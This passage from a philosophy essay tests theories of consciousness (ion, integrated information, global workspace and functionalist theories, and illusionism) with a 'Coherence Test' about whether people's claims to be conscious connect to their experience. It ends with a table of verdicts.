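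Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, raise the related worry that it is unclear what an internal structure explains if it is independent of the mechanisms that generate behaviour. In their model, the state of a whole system acts back on its parts through a feedback loop. The Coherence Test is less strict than their requirement in that a common cause of consciousness and the claims would be enough to pass. It is also stricter, because a whole that controlled Carla's hands but had no influence on her claims would meet their requirement but fail the test.

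### Predictions that reports can't check

Kleiner and Hoel think that the unfolding argument is one case of their general result about predictions and reports. In their notation, the data *o* from an experiment include *oᵢ*, which describes the inside of the system, and *oᵣ*, which contains the report. A researcher uses a theory and *oᵢ* to predict a set of possible experiences, *pred*(*o*), and uses *oᵣ* to infer an experience, *inf*(*o*). There is a mismatch if *inf*(*o*) isn't in *pred*(*o*).

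Replacing Carla with Silas produced a mismatch of this kind for the ion theory. If a system's insides and its reports can vary independently, then for every possible report, some replacement will produce a mismatch, so either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. Kleiner and Hoel's replacements include feedforward networks and universal computers.

At the other extreme, where the theory is unfalsifiable, *oᵢ* = *f*(*oᵣ*) for some function *f*. No experiment could then produce a mismatch, so running one would teach us nothing.

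Theories of temperature don't have this difficulty. A physicist can calculate the temperature of a gas from the average energy of its molecules and then check the result with a thermometer, which responds to temperature itself. Consciousness researchers usually assume that the brain's physical state determines both the scan and the report.

One way out is to test theories only on human beings. Kleiner and Hoel object that the behaviour of other animals would then be worthless as evidence, even against a theory implying that an animal writhing on the floor felt no pain. They add that researchers can already alter activity inside a human brain with magnetic pulses, so even in people, brain activity might vary while the report stays the same. *The substitution argument*, a blog post about their paper, proposes more modestly that the many theorists who aim to explain only how human or vertebrate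 brains produce consciousness can allow other systems to produce it in other ways. Ganesh (2020), in *C-Wars*, argues that a broad class of functionalist theories escapes the problem because these theories make the same prediction about any replacement that keeps the function, so the replacements Kleiner and Hoel need don't exist for them.

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) proposes a different way to avoid the problem, a theory on which consciousness requires continual learning. He draws on a result that a fixed feedforward network can't replace a recurrent one that keeps changing as it learns. He argues that present language models, which don't learn once in use, can't be conscious according to any theory that is both testable and informative. That conclusion assumes that consciousness must be something such a theory could capture.

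### Experience as evidence, and a perfect experiment

Albantakis objects that the unfolding argument ignores first-person experience. In her view, a healthy adult can check a report of an experience against the experience itself. For example, a neuroscientist who applies a magnetic pulse to her own visual cortex knows from her own experience whether she saw a flash. Albantakis holds that the unfolded network can't make this check, so its reports don't deserve the same trust.

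This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nothing can test IIT, because if experience is evidence, researchers have more evidence than a system's outputs. The answer helps less against the Coherence Test. The neuroscientist's judgment that she saw a flash, and the note she makes of it, have counterparts in a system that goes through the same states without loops. Her experience is evidence that there was a flash, but not that she needed loops to have that experience.

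In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, Cohen and Dennett imagine a "perfect experiment" to test theories that separate experience from mental functions such as attention, memory and speech. Surgeons isolate the parts of a patient's brain that process colour. These areas still work exactly as before but can't send signals to the areas responsible for attention, decisions or language. The rest of his vision is normal.

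Shown a red apple, he says that he sees an apple but no colour. If red used to make him tense, it no longer does, because the colour areas can't affect his emotions either. Several theories still seem to imply that he experiences red. Victor Lamme and Block, for example, hold that visual experience consists in signals passing back and forth between visual areas. On these theories, the patient would be having an experience that he sincerely denies. Cohen and Dennett ask what could disprove the theories if his denial doesn't.

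Cohen and Dennett argue that connecting the isolated colour areas to a loudspeaker wouldn't produce any reports, because the areas can't choose words or decide to speak. Adding equipment that could do both would probably produce reports of colour, but it would also connect the areas to the functions in dispute. Cohen and Dennett don't think consciousness requires behaviour, though. In their view, a completely paralysed patient can be conscious if he can still attend to what he hears and remember it.

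On the ion theory, Silas makes a claim without having the experience, whereas on Lamme and Block's theory the patient has the experience without making the claim. The patient's kind of mistake does much less damage to our evidence. If a fuel gauge sometimes reads "empty" when the tank is full, but never reads "full" when it is empty, you can trust it whenever it reads "full". Similarly, even if we failed to report half of our experiences of colour, the reports we did make could all be reliable.

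These arguments about experiments concern whether anyone could find out that a theory was false, while the Coherence Test concerns whether we would be justified in relying on people's claims to be conscious if the theory were true. The answers can differ. On a crude behaviourist theory, anything that acts conscious is conscious. That connects our claims with consciousness about as closely as possible, so the theory passes the Coherence Test, but no experiment could refute it. Hoel's learning theory may have the opposite problem. Suppose something stopped all learning in Carla's brain for ten seconds and left the signals otherwise unchanged. She could presumably still say that her tooth ached. If the theory implies that she would be unconscious then, it faces the Coherence Test, even if researchers can test it in other ways.

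### When functionalism passes

A functionalist theory doesn't pass the test automatically. Carla's pupils narrow in bright light, and this reflex is a function. But a theory on which the reflex makes her conscious would fail, because someone without the reflex could make all of her claims for the same reasons. To pass, a functionalist theory has to base consciousness on a function that helps to cause the claims.

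Global workspace theory is a good candidate. It holds that the brain contains many specialised systems that work largely on their own, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other systems. When the workspace broadcasts the signal from Carla's tooth, her speech systems can use it, and she says that her tooth aches. She wouldn't say this if the signal never reached the workspace.

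Thorat and Chopra ask for more than this. They want a functionalist theory to say which internal states matter, how other parts of the system read them, and why this leads both to ordinary reports and to the feeling that experience is private or hard to explain. They warn against picking one useful operation, such as broadcasting, and leaving the rest unexplained. A theory that met their requirements would show in detail how it passes the Coherence Test.

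But a biochemical theorist can use the test against the workspace theory too. If an enormous table listed a reply Carla might give at every point in every possible conversation, a machine that looked up its replies there would make all her claims without having a workspace. If the workspace theorist says that this machine is unconscious, he seems to be in the same position as the ion theorist.

He isn't, because the machine doesn't share the causes of Carla's claims. Someone had to fill in the table, presumably by finding out what Carla would say, so the machine is closer to the actor groaning "my tooth aches". A species that had come to talk about its experiences by itself, using some arrangement other than a workspace, would be harder to dismiss. If the theorist denied that this species was conscious, he would have to explain why our arrangement was the right one, and the calculation with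 ten realizers would apply to him. A functional theory therefore does best if it includes only what any being would need to arrive at such claims for itself. But nobody knows what that is, which is a problem for the functionalist. Albantakis complains that workspace theorists haven't even said precisely what counts as a workspace. A few neurons might fit the usual description, though most supporters of the theory don't want to call them conscious.

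### Seeing more letters than one can name

Block believes that we experience more than we can report. If he is right, even a function that causes all our reports might not be the whole basis of consciousness. His best-known evidence comes from an experiment by George Sperling, in which people briefly saw nine to twelve letters and could then name only some of them. But if a cue after the display told them which group to report, they could name all the letters in that group. They didn't know in advance which group they would need, so the information about every group must have lasted until the cue. People also said that they saw all the letters. Block believes them, and infers that they had a detailed experience of letters they couldn't report.

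Cohen and Dennett reply that the brain may store the letters unconsciously until the cue directs attention to some of them, and that before the cue, people are conscious of a few letters and aware that there are others. In another version of the experiment, researchers unexpectedly replaced some letters with letter-like shapes, and people still said they had seen only letters. Similarly, readers don't notice when a computer turns every word except the one they are looking at into rows of Xs.

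The letter-like shapes are a problem for Block if he relies on what people say about how much they saw. They said the same thing with real letters and with false ones, so their statements didn't depend on the details. Block could answer that they experienced the shapes in detail but didn't sort them into letters and non-letters. That would explain the mistake, but it would also mean we shouldn't trust their reports of seeing letters.

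Block's view can pass the Coherence Test anyway. The test requires the claims we make to be connected with experience, but it doesn't require every experience to lead to a claim. If visual activity is conscious and some of it causes reports, those reports aren't accidental just because other activity causes none. The problem is Block's further claim that a system could make the same reports, for the same functional reasons, without any experience. Someone can believe in unreported experience without accepting that claim. A functionalist, for example, can believe in unreported experience if he thinks the function behind consciousness sometimes operates without leading to a report.

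### Whether the test leads to illusionism

Illusionists can accept everything a functionalist says about the causes of our claims, but they deny that the claims are true in the sense people usually intend. On their view, Carla's brain represents her toothache as having a private quality that no physical description could capture, but nothing has such a quality. Philosophers call the task of explaining why physical processes come with experience the hard problem. The forum post *no ghost in the machine* predicts that the hard problem will turn out not to exist, leaving only the question of why so many people come to believe in it.

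If illusionism is true, our claims to be conscious are false, so they can't be true by luck. They also can't be connected with the consciousness they report, because there is none. The test assumes that we are conscious and is about how a theory relates our claims to that fact, so it gives no result for a theory that denies we are conscious.

Still, the critic of biochemistry says that Carla's organisation would produce her claims whether or not she had the right chemistry. An illusionist can ask why we should then believe in anything beyond the organisation. In his dialogue, Tomasik tells his dualist opponent that Occam's razor favours the view that the opponent is a zombie who merely claims to be something more. The critic's argument may lead to the same conclusion.

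We can check this by adding illusionism to the calculation with ten realizers. Suppose we start with probabilities of 0.45 for the functional theory, 0.45 for the theory that exactly one realizer is conscious, and 0.10 for illusionism. First we learn that people say they are conscious. All three theories predict this, so the probabilities stay the same. If we then add that what people say is true, we multiply the functional theory's probability by 1, the one-realizer theory's by 1/10, and illusionism's by 0, which leaves 0.45, 0.045 and 0. Dividing by the total of 0.495 gives about 0.91, 0.09 and 0.

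The evidence that counts against the one-realizer theory also rules out illusionism. An illusionist who rejects that evidence can't use this calculation against biochemical theories and needs an argument that doesn't rely on that evidence, such as Chalmers's coincidence argument.

How strong that argument seems depends on which other theories we accept. If consciousness can be one of the functional causes of our claims about it, we don't have to choose between luck and illusion. But someone who thinks zombies show that consciousness can't be a function has fewer options. She may have to accept either that the laws of nature contain a coincidence or that she has been wrong about being conscious.

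The difference between functionalism and illusionism is also smaller for some claims than for others. An illusionist can agree that Carla's tooth aches if this means only that she is in the state that makes her wince, complain and want it to stop. If she adds that the ache has a quality no science could explain, the illusionist would disagree with her, and so would many functionalists.

The verdicts on the main theories are as follows:

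| Theory | Verdict | Premise that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemical theory, such as the ion theory | Fails, if duplicates are possible | Premise 3: the chemistry can vary while function stays fixed |
| Dualism with laws that tie consciousness to function | Passes under our laws, but needs luck in the laws themselves | Premise 3 is false: our laws don't allow an unconscious duplicate |
| Dualism with laws that tie consciousness to chemistry | Fails, if duplicates are possible | Premise 3, as for the ion theory |
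| Dualism in which the mind acts on the brain | Passes only if nothing unconscious could do the mind's job | Premise 3, with the mind in place of the chemistry |
| Integrated information theory | Faces the test, with better replies than the ion theory | Premise 3, with causal structure in place of the chemistry |
| Functional theory whose function helps to cause the claims | Passes, if any being that arrives at such claims for itself needs that function | Premise 3 is false: nothing can share the causes of the claims and lack the function |
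| Functional theory whose function plays no part in the claims | Fails | Premise 3: that function can vary while the causes of the claims stay fixed |
| Experience without access | Can pass, since unreported experiences don't make reports accidental | Premise 3: it fails only if the reports could have the same causes without experience |
| Illusionism | No verdict | The assumption behind step 6 that our claims are mostly true |
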